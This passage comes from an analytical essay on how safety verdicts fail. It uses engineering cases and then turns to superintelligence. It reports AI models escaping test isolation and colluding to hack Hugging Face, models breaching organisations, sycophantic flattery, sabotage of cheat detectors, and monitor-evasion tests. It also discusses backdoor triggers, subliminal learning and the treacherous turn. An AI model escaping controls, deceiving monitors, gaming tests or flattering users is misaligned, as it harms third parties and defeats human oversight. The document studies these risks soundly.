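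Hansson (2006) reports in *Safe Design* that, in standard accounts of structural mechanics, safety factors compensate for "possibly unknown failure mechanisms" as well as heavy loads, poor materials, imperfect theory and human error. Yet Hansson also writes that a safety factor typically protects against one particular mechanism, so a beam may need one factor for permanent bending and another for fatigue. Extra steel helps against any unknown mechanism that overloads the steel, but not against other kinds. Similarly, a hundredfold margin on the amount of CFC a person can safely breathe would not have protected the ozone layer.

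Even when a hazard is known, people can mistake damage for evidence of a safety margin. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, describes how NASA officials treated the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so the officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

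Hansson's example of a defence against the unknown is a lifeboat. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship and a calculation that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life saved. He argues that a good engineer would still include them, because the calculation may be wrong. Unlike a thicker hull, lifeboats can save passengers whatever sinks the ship. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need probabilities for setting priorities and safety factors for dangers that nobody can put a meaningful probability on.

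### The chance that the argument is flawed

Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could correct itself for the possibility that it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the correction from outside. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, and never with both, so the two probabilities add up:

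P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, this turns the sum into

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Analysts who call the catastrophe impossible set this to zero, but its overall probability, P(X), can still be above zero because they may have made a mistake.

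A report may calculate a one in a million risk of catastrophe using an argument that has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed. The true risk then depends on how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument were flawed.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Risk from a sound argument, per million | Risk from a flawed argument, per million | Total, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
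| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 100 | 101 |

If the chance of a flaw is one in a hundred, that possible flaw accounts for ten elevenths of the total risk. Even if the engineers improved their design enough to cut the calculated risk from one in a million to one in a billion, the total would fall only from 11 per million to 10.

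An underestimated hazard and an unforeseen mechanism can both make A false, and the formula treats them alike. Ord and colleagues do separate three places where an argument can fail: its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. A slip in the arithmetic produces a wrong number. A missing term is more likely to come from the theory or the model. Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which he based on how fast it loses heat. Radioactive decay also heats the Earth, and nobody knew about it at the time. (Their example of a failed model has aged less well. It is Castle Bravo, with the lithium-7 explanation that Los Alamos has since rejected.)

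It is hard to say how often safety arguments are flawed, so Ord and colleagues start from retractions of biomedical papers. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a minimum, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also note that hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. A safety review of a major physics experiment probably has more careful readers than an average medical paper, and many errors would not change its conclusion. Still, 1 in 1,000 seems like a fair guess.

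### Two particle colliders

The test case in *Probing the Improbable* is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Critics had suggested that a collision might tip empty space into a lower energy state that would spread at the speed of light, create a *strangelet* (a clump of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself), or make a black hole that swallows the planet. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar and even more violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived.

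One influential paper used this argument to put the strangelet risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, near New York, below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, more than a million times the 2 in a billion limit it was supposed to establish.

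Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument from the Earth's survival. Even in a universe where most planets get destroyed, every observer lives on one that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. Physicists had therefore relied on a flawed argument, a possibility the formula accounts for. But the corrected estimate was lower than the original, so a flaw in the reasoning doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater.

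The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that any black holes produced by the Large Hadron Collider, at CERN in Geneva, would not endanger the Earth. Several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have produced charged black holes that got stuck in the Earth long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or black holes like them would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise the paper because a mistake in one argument would not invalidate the others.

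They still concluded that the safety report should not be the last word. A disaster would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the risk must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent, and they saw no basis for that confidence. Mangano was far more confident. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes him as speaking of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low, however good the physics is.

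### Objections to the formula

A flaw can also mean that the risk is lower than calculated, but a reported risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so nearly any mistake that matters will raise it. Ord and colleagues accept that their own formula may be wrong too, and suppose a 90 percent chance that people should take reported risks at face value. Their method raises a reported risk of one in a billion to one in a million. With that 90 percent chance included, the risk is still about one in ten million.

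Another worry is that the formula forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. This argument works for pencils but is dangerous when applied to a new technology. Before 1974, there was no known plausible mechanism by which a spray can might damage the ozone layer. People have always dropped things, but they had never before released hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year of a gas that almost nothing destroys.

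*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a similar worry, known as Pascal's mugging, in which someone uses a tiny chance of an enormous disaster to justify any demand. It replies that the problem hardly arises with AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That is true of present estimates, but scientists who certified superintelligence as safe would presumably claim a very small risk, and the chance of a flaw in their argument would then matter a great deal.

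The most problematic number is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what it is, and in the table above, changing this guess alone moves the total from 1.1 to 101 per million. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a reported risk is too precise to believe than for producing a replacement estimate.

### NASA's allowance for what it missed

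NASA has tried to use experience to estimate the risk that assessments of new systems leave out. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, covers both *unknown* risks, which are scenarios that nobody has identified, and *underappreciated* risks, whose importance analysts have not fully understood. These correspond closely to the two kinds of failure, but the paper combines them in a single allowance.

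The Space Shuttle is an unusually good case to study because, after three decades of flights, NASA recalculated what the risk had been at each launch. The following estimates are for the chance of losing the crew or vehicle on one flight.

| Estimate | Source of the figure | Risk per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | A consulting firm, from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | A second firm, with more use of past data | About 1 in 35 |
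| Reported after Challenger | NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Reported after Challenger | Working engineers | About 1 in 100 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house assessment, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | An unpublished NASA analysis | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full assessments after the loss of Columbia | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| In hindsight | NASA's recalculation for the first flight | 1 in 12 |

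The estimates from 1995 onwards are for a vehicle that NASA had already improved, so they aren't directly comparable with 1 in 12. The 1983 estimate was far closer than the one from engineering judgement, probably because it made more use of data. Feynman reports that a range safety officer did something similar, counting 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. A count like this includes rockets that failed in ways nobody had listed beforehand.

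Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because NASA was not dealing with the main causes. Large improvements came only after the Challenger and Columbia accidents had made those causes obvious. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the risk just before Challenger's last launch was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have given.

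The hindsight figures need some caution. NASA completed 24 shuttle flights without a loss before Challenger's last. At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of that was only about 12 percent. Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, quotes a newspaper report of a retrospective NASA study that put the risk even higher, at 1 in 9 for the first nine flights. Either NASA was lucky, or analysts who knew how both crews had died gave those causes too much weight.

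Benjamin and colleagues derive a *margin ratio* from the Shuttle and other systems. It is the extra risk that certifiers should add, expressed as a multiple of the calculated risk. They suggest a ratio of about 1 for a new system built with familiar technology and little time pressure, and up to 9 for one built by a rigid hierarchy under extreme time pressure. The typical value for a complex new system is 4, so if analysts calculate a risk of 1 in 500, a certifier should assume 5 in 500, or 1 in 100. The ratio falls to zero after at least 125 flights or other cycles of use, provided the failure rate has levelled off.

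The figure for nuclear power is similar. The first full risk assessment of American reactors, published in 1975, predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, three had occurred worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, roughly four times the predicted rate. Risk assessments can also underestimate failures in new rockets. Across 19 launch systems, 28 percent of early launches failed, compared with 7 percent of all launches. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that assessments usually describe a mature rocket, after testing and flight experience have removed many faults.

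These multiples are a sensible allowance for wrong numbers in a risk calculation, but they are much less useful for missing terms. Benjamin and colleagues classify both Shuttle losses as underappreciated, since engineers knew beforehand that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. The best data behind the margin therefore come from known hazards.

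Multiplying the calculated risk is also the wrong way to correct for a hazard the calculation left out. Benjamin and colleagues justify it by arguing that measures against known risks often reduce unknown ones too. After the Columbia accident, for example, NASA inspected the orbiter in space for foam damage, and the inspections could also find holes made by tiny meteoroids. They admit that this argument fails when a safeguard is very narrow. Multiplication fails badly when the calculated risk is close to zero. The known risks of CFCs in a refrigerator were so small that multiplying them by five would still have given a reassuring result.

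### What a clean record proves

Certifiers can also ignore the list of scenarios and count accidents. If a treatment kills each patient with probability p, the chance that n patients all survive is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n do survive, any p that puts this chance below 5 percent is hard to believe. For small p, the chance is about e⁻ᵖⁿ, which equals 0.05 when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, certifiers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

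Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting new operations with no deaths, and advised using it when there were more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 300 operations in a row without a death can rule out a death rate above 1 percent, but not a rate of half a percent.

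The Shuttle's 24 successful flights were slightly too few for the shortcut, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of about 12 percent, so the record was compatible with every estimate in the table, including 1 in 12. To support management's figure of 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, or one a day for more than 800 years.

The rule's great strength is that it covers harms nobody has listed, since a patient who dies from an undescribed cause still counts as a death. But it covers only harms that the trials can trigger and that somebody is in a position to notice. Flights in warm weather could not test how an O-ring behaves in the cold. If none of the 2.3 billion spray cans sold in 1968 had poisoned its user, the rule would have put the risk of poisoning below about 1 in 770 million per can, but that figure would have had no bearing on the ozone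 layer. The rule also misses harms that appear only after the trial has ended, as with DES. For this reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone told that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

Some statisticians think the rule is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism builds up when analysts combine several such limits. Suppose a machine has ten parts, each of which has passed 300 tests. Adding the limits gives a 10 percent risk of failure, although all ten parts are very unlikely to be as risky as their limits. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using everything else known about the risk instead of a deliberately cautious limit. This is good advice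 for a part that resembles thousands of earlier parts. With something really new, the analyst has little other knowledge to use, and some of it may be wrong, such as a belief that his list is complete.

### When the experts agree

A poll of experts can fail in the same two ways as a calculation. Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and an expert who examines the relevant hazard calls a dangerous technology safe 30 percent of the time and a safe one safe 90 percent of the time. A verdict of "safe" is three times as likely if the technology is safe as if it is dangerous, so each independent verdict of "safe" divides the odds of danger by three.

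| Experts who all say "safe" | Remaining chance of danger: known hazard, each checks it independently | Known hazard, all rely on the same study | Mechanism that none of them has considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 3.6% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 3.6% | 10% |

For a known hazard, agreement among experts is excellent evidence if they are independent, but it loses most of its value if they share a source. Ten experts like these would all miss a real danger about six times in a million if they worked separately. If there is a 5 percent chance that all ten trust the same misleading measurement, they will all miss the danger at least 5 percent of the time, and adding a hundred more experts who trust it too won't lower that minimum. This was part of the problem with asbestos in the 1950s, when experts who expected the cancers to disappear relied on much the same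 short follow-up of workers.

Disagreement among independent experts can also reveal a mistake. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a flight to fail. NASA management gave 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at its Marshall centre 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. At least some of them had to be badly wrong, even though they could all study the same machine. Polling only managers would not have revealed this disagreement.

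The last column of the table stays at 10 percent because experts who have never thought of a mechanism will say "safe" whether it exists or not. Chemists in 1970 would have called CFCs safe whether or not the gases destroyed ozone, so their agreement was no evidence about ozone.

Agreement is some evidence of safety if the experts have seriously looked for new mechanisms. If their search had an even chance of finding a real one and found nothing, the 10 percent falls to about 5. A search is also more likely to succeed if the experts think independently. Suppose each of 100 experts has a 1 percent chance of thinking of the mechanism. If they come from different fields and think differently, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of them will. If they all had the same training and tend to have the same ideas, the chance may be little better than 1 percent. And if one of them does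 find it, a poll taken before she has convinced anyone will show that 99 percent of experts consider the technology safe.

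## Which error a verdict on superintelligence is more exposed to

A scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe could be wrong because scientists misjudged a danger they had studied for years, or because they missed one that nobody had described. At present the first error looks more likely, because the tests for familiar dangers are weak and the companies that run most of these tests also want to sell the systems they are testing. Better tests would make the first error less likely, perhaps even less likely than the second.

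### The dangers that already have names

People described the main dangers of superintelligence long before anyone could try to build it. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early description of misalignment when he warned that a machine might pursue the purpose its makers had given it, instead of the one they wanted, and act too fast for them to interfere. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a deceptive version, which he called the *treacherous turn*. A weak AI system behaves well so that people will release it, and stops once it is too strong for anyone to correct. People can foresee misuse, such as ordering an AI system to help with a weapon, with little or no theory.

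If one of these dangers caused a disaster after scientists had approved a system, an investigator would easily find warnings dated before the approval and would classify the failure as an underestimated known hazard.

People can identify a danger long before they know how to solve it. Miotti, of ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that no technical solution is in sight. Engineers grow AI systems from data instead of writing them line by line, and he cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that people understand perhaps 3 percent of what happens inside. That figure can only be an impression, since nobody knows how to measure the total. But if it is even roughly right, scientists would be approving safeguards for a process they mostly don't understand. The British factory inspectors of 1931 were better placed because Merewether had examined asbestos workers, whereas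 nobody can examine a superintelligence yet.

### How Anthropic rates its own models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regularly publishes its own rating of the risk that misaligned models will contribute to a catastrophe. It began in 2025 with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, calling the risk "very low, but not completely negligible", and used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6.

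Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, still gave the rating as "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview, a powerful model that the company had withheld from wide release in April. The rating had risen to "low" by the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, and was the same three weeks later in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

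| Date | Models | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Early 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Low |

Anthropic raised the rating in a general risk report in August. On 30 July, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests of their hacking ability, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April, well before the company published its July rating. In the September card, Anthropic attributed the higher rating to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures of this kind, and added that its arguments "likely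 still supported a lower risk designation".

Anthropic therefore kept its argument but trusted it less. This is close to what Ord and colleagues recommend, and a company under commercial pressure deserves some credit for doing it. But the incidents involved a familiar kind of danger, and Anthropic changed the rating only after a public embarrassment. Outsiders can't tell how far the rating moved, because Anthropic attaches no numbers to "low" and "very low".

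The July rating also rested on less new evidence than its date suggests. Anthropic reasoned that the risk had not risen since the assessment of Mythos Preview, because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than an earlier model, Fable 5, and behaved no worse. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises the same shortcut in that model's card. It argues that the "very low" rating is more reassuring than the evidence justifies, partly because models may recognise when they are being tested, and partly because the AI models grading the tests closely resemble the ones being graded. It does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, adds that the absence of a disaster so far is only weak evidence against a rising risk.

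Some of the evidence in the September card comes from tests in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a second model, the monitor, noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22 percent of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9 percent with it on. Mythos Preview had succeeded 15 percent of the time in both settings, but against an older and weaker monitor. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining oversight than its predecessor had been at release. The control claim therefore depends on monitors improving about as fast as the models do, which may not continue.

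Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about "known" and "unknown" misalignment. The company uses "unknown" for a type of defect that has already been described, such as a consistent hidden aim, but that a particular model might have without anybody having detected it. The term does not refer to mechanisms nobody has described. The seventh of the report's eight claims, "Threat modeling is sufficient", comes closest to a claim of completeness and takes up about two pages of a very long document.

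A case of misuse risk shows how such a list can include a well-known hazard but omit some of the places where it could arise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters against helping with biological weapons were missing from the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. Anthropic's February report had not considered those platforms. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the actual risk, but it changed the February rating from very low to low and now expects "other, similar issues unknown to us".

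### Two failures at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praised bad ideas, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened another signal that had limited flattery.

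*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already described the mechanism. It found flattery in five AI assistants and showed that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery but did not test for it specifically before release. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the model anyway because the measurements looked good and the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

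The second failure did more damage. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped the controls isolating them from the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running under reduced safeguards and communicated through unauthorised channels. In its *Brief independent investigation* (2026), the research organisation METR counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated *agents* (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own). About 700 of them joined the attack.

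OpenAI judged that the test environment would contain the models, and that verdict failed. The company had good reason to doubt it. In 2024 it had reported that its o1 model used a fault in the testing setup to reach its target when a hacking exercise was broken. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

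The cooperation between the agents was perhaps the most surprising part, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) had listed collusion as one of three main ways groups of AI systems could fail. Anyone who took that seriously would have checked whether the agents could reach one another.

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Hugging Face incident, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
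| Had anyone described the mechanism? | Yes, by 2023 | Yes, OpenAI itself in 2024 |
| Did the assessors know? | Yes | In part; they missed some of the warning signs |
| Was it on the list? | Not in the tests before release | Yes, which is why OpenAI isolated the models |
| What size did they give it? | None | Small, because they trusted the isolation |
| Could a test have shown the truth? | Yes | Probably |
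| Kind of failure | Underestimated known hazard | Underestimated known hazard |

The "probably" in the last column is based on OpenAI's claim, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI is also the main source for the warnings in May and June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

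Accounts of why the agents did it have already changed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass a test. A month later, METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be working out how the test was scored. As with Castle Bravo, the classification does not depend on which account is right, because better isolation would have protected Hugging Face in either case.

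Both incidents became known because somebody noticed the harm quickly. Like the European Environment Agency's cases, they are therefore a poor guide to how common unforeseen mechanisms are.

### Routes the assessors cannot list

The case for an unforeseen mechanism begins with the definition of superintelligence as a system that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything. Such a system would be better than people at finding ways to reach a goal, including ways that their safeguards do not cover.

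In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that scientists could know that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat its safeguards without being able to describe how. They compare this to a chess game against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. A spectator can't predict Stockfish's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but can confidently predict that it will beat a human opponent. Similarly, a list of attack routes written by people would leave out any that people can't think of.

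Bostrom retells an experiment that involved no superior intelligence. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell let an automatic search program design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It found a design that worked even though the researchers thought it should not. The circuit was using the tracks on its board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. The researchers had considered the circuit's components but not the rest of the room.

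Blocking routes one at a time may not help much either. If designers forbid one way of reaching an outcome but leave the system's goal unchanged, the next best way is often very similar to the forbidden one and still allowed. Yudkowsky has called this problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Even after blocking fifty routes, a designer has no evidence that there isn't another.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagrees with much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that before any AI system could overpower humanity with an exotic new technology, other systems would already be able to do it by more ordinary means. The first disaster would then probably come by a route that people had described, because the easier routes become available sooner. The Hugging Face incident fits his view better than Yudkowsky's. It involved many agents and a lot of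 persistence, but OpenAI's description of it contains nothing that a security engineer would have considered impossible.

However, Christiano's argument is about which disaster would come first if developers carried on. Scientists would give a safety verdict only once they were satisfied that the boring routes to disaster were closed. If they were right, only the exotic routes would remain.

### Two surprises from the laboratory

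The chess argument is hard to test, but AI research has repeatedly surprised the people who do it. Two surprises from 2025 are especially relevant because they concern how models become misaligned.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model questions on unrelated subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time. For example, it said AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to a user who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. On a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the further-trained model's rate was about 6 percent.

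The effect apparently depended on the implied intention behind the flawed code. When the users in the training examples explained that they needed insecure code for a computer security class, the assistant's code was the same but the model did not become misaligned. In another version, the team added a trigger phrase to the examples with flawed code, and the model then gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present. A certifier who didn't know the phrase would have seen a well-behaved model.

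Before publication, the team tested whether other researchers would have expected the result. They showed AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental outcomes, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans. This is good evidence because the respondents did not know which results were real, so hindsight had little effect on their answers. It would be better if they had also given probabilities, since people can be surprised by a result they thought had a one in five chance.

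Other researchers soon described this unexpected hazard in more detail. Within four months, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reported patterns inside the model that corresponded to a kind of villainous character and could predict the effect. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore the model. In November, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in training environments that Anthropic uses in practice. In 12 percent of trials, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged code meant to detect such cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misalignment.

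The second surprise concerned data that looked harmless. AI developers often train a new model on text written by an existing one, and Anthropic lists such text among the training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Filtering out anything objectionable is a natural precaution, and *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it is enough. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

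The same thing happened with misalignment. The teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of questions, compared with none for the original model and less than 1 percent for students of aligned teachers.

The trait passed from teacher to student only when both had started from the same model, or from closely related ones. A simplified version of the team's mathematical argument shows why. Suppose that the teacher and student start with identical internal settings, and that the teacher's extra training moves its settings a small distance in direction d. Let J be the table of numbers that describes how the model's output on some input changes when its settings change. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by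 about Jd. If the student learns to imitate the teacher by reducing the squared difference, its own settings move in the direction JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher whenever their outputs differ. The input can be anything, including a request for random numbers. This result holds only for small steps from the same starting point. Real training takes many large steps, so the experiments were still necessary.

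Part of the mechanism had been shown in 2015, when Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a small model to imitate a larger one that recognised handwritten digits, leaving out every picture of a 3. After they adjusted one setting, the small model recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in a test. A careful reader could have concluded that a model's outputs carry more information than they appear to, but would hardly have predicted that filtered lists of numbers could transmit hostility to humans, or known what precaution to take.

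Both findings count as mechanisms that nobody had described before 2025, judging by the precautions they call for. Developers had been filtering data for bad content, which was reasonable but missed these mechanisms, just as testing whether CFCs poison people missed the damage to the ozone layer. The experiments were cheap and nobody seems to have been hurt, so the findings also show that researchers can fill gaps in the list of known mechanisms before harm occurs, though nobody knows how many gaps are left.

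### Does "loss of control" name a mechanism?

The outcome in both cases was misalignment, which Wiener had described in 1960, so one could argue that neither finding added a new danger. By that reasoning, no disaster with superintelligence could count as unforeseen, because every one would involve a loss of control, which people have been warning about for decades.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the mechanisms that start a catastrophe from the states in which it could end: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the permanent loss of human influence over the future. The starting points include misaligned systems that act on their own, human misuse, careless organisations and competition between developers. People could also lose influence gradually by handing over one decision after another, without any attack or accident. Sienicki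 and Sienicki insist that each step between start and end needs its own evidence.

"Loss of control" comes at the end of these chains, as an outcome that several mechanisms could produce, much as "lung damage" covers asbestosis, cancer and smoke inhalation. Whether such a general warning makes the hazard a known one depends on the decision being made. A legislature deciding whether to allow superintelligence at all can act on the warning, because a ban works against every route to loss of control. If the ban were lifted and a disaster followed, the legislature would have underestimated a known hazard. A scientist deciding whether a particular system is safe to switch on needs to know which components, data and connections to check, and she can't learn that from the general warning. If a disaster then came by a route nobody had described, her verdict would have failed because of an unforeseen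 mechanism.

The condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* combines both decisions, because it would use a consensus about safety to end a prohibition. Its critics and defenders could therefore classify the same disaster differently in hindsight and both be right.

### What waiting for consensus does to the odds

Hardly anyone seems to have compared the two errors directly for superintelligence, so the comparison has to be inferred from evidence gathered for other purposes. The timing of a consensus matters most, because scientists would not agree that superintelligence was safe while misalignment or deception still looked unsolved. By the time they agreed, it would have passed whatever tests they had for every named danger. That would remove many of the known hazards but would not reduce the undescribed ones.

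A made-up example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that half of all designs for a superintelligence are dangerous in some way that people have named. The tests pass every design without such a danger, but they also mistakenly pass a fraction m of the dangerous ones. Among the designs that pass, the share with a named danger is

0.5m / (0.5m + 0.5) = m / (1 + m)

Suppose also that 5 percent of designs are dangerous through a mechanism nobody has described, and that the tests have no effect on this.

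| Dangerous designs that pass the tests (m) | Remaining chance of a named danger | Chance of an undescribed danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 33% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.1% | 5% |
| 1 in 20 | 4.8% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0% | 5% |

Waiting for consensus changes the main danger from a named one to an undescribed one only if the tests are good. The 5 percent figure for designs made dangerous by undescribed mechanisms is a guess, but a different guess would only change the miss rate at which the two dangers are equal. At 20 percent, they would be equal when the tests missed one dangerous design in four.

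There are several reasons to think that m is high at present. Repeating a test on ordinary products catches more of the bad ones, but a deceptive system that recognised tests could pass them however often they were repeated. Anthropic found elevated levels of such recognition in Opus 5, though it thought this was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions. OpenAI's isolation failed against systems far short of superintelligence. Developers also run most of the tests themselves, so the scientists' opinions would not be independent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company has since added test scenarios modelled on real incidents. This should reduce m for repetitions of those incidents, but perhaps not for much else.

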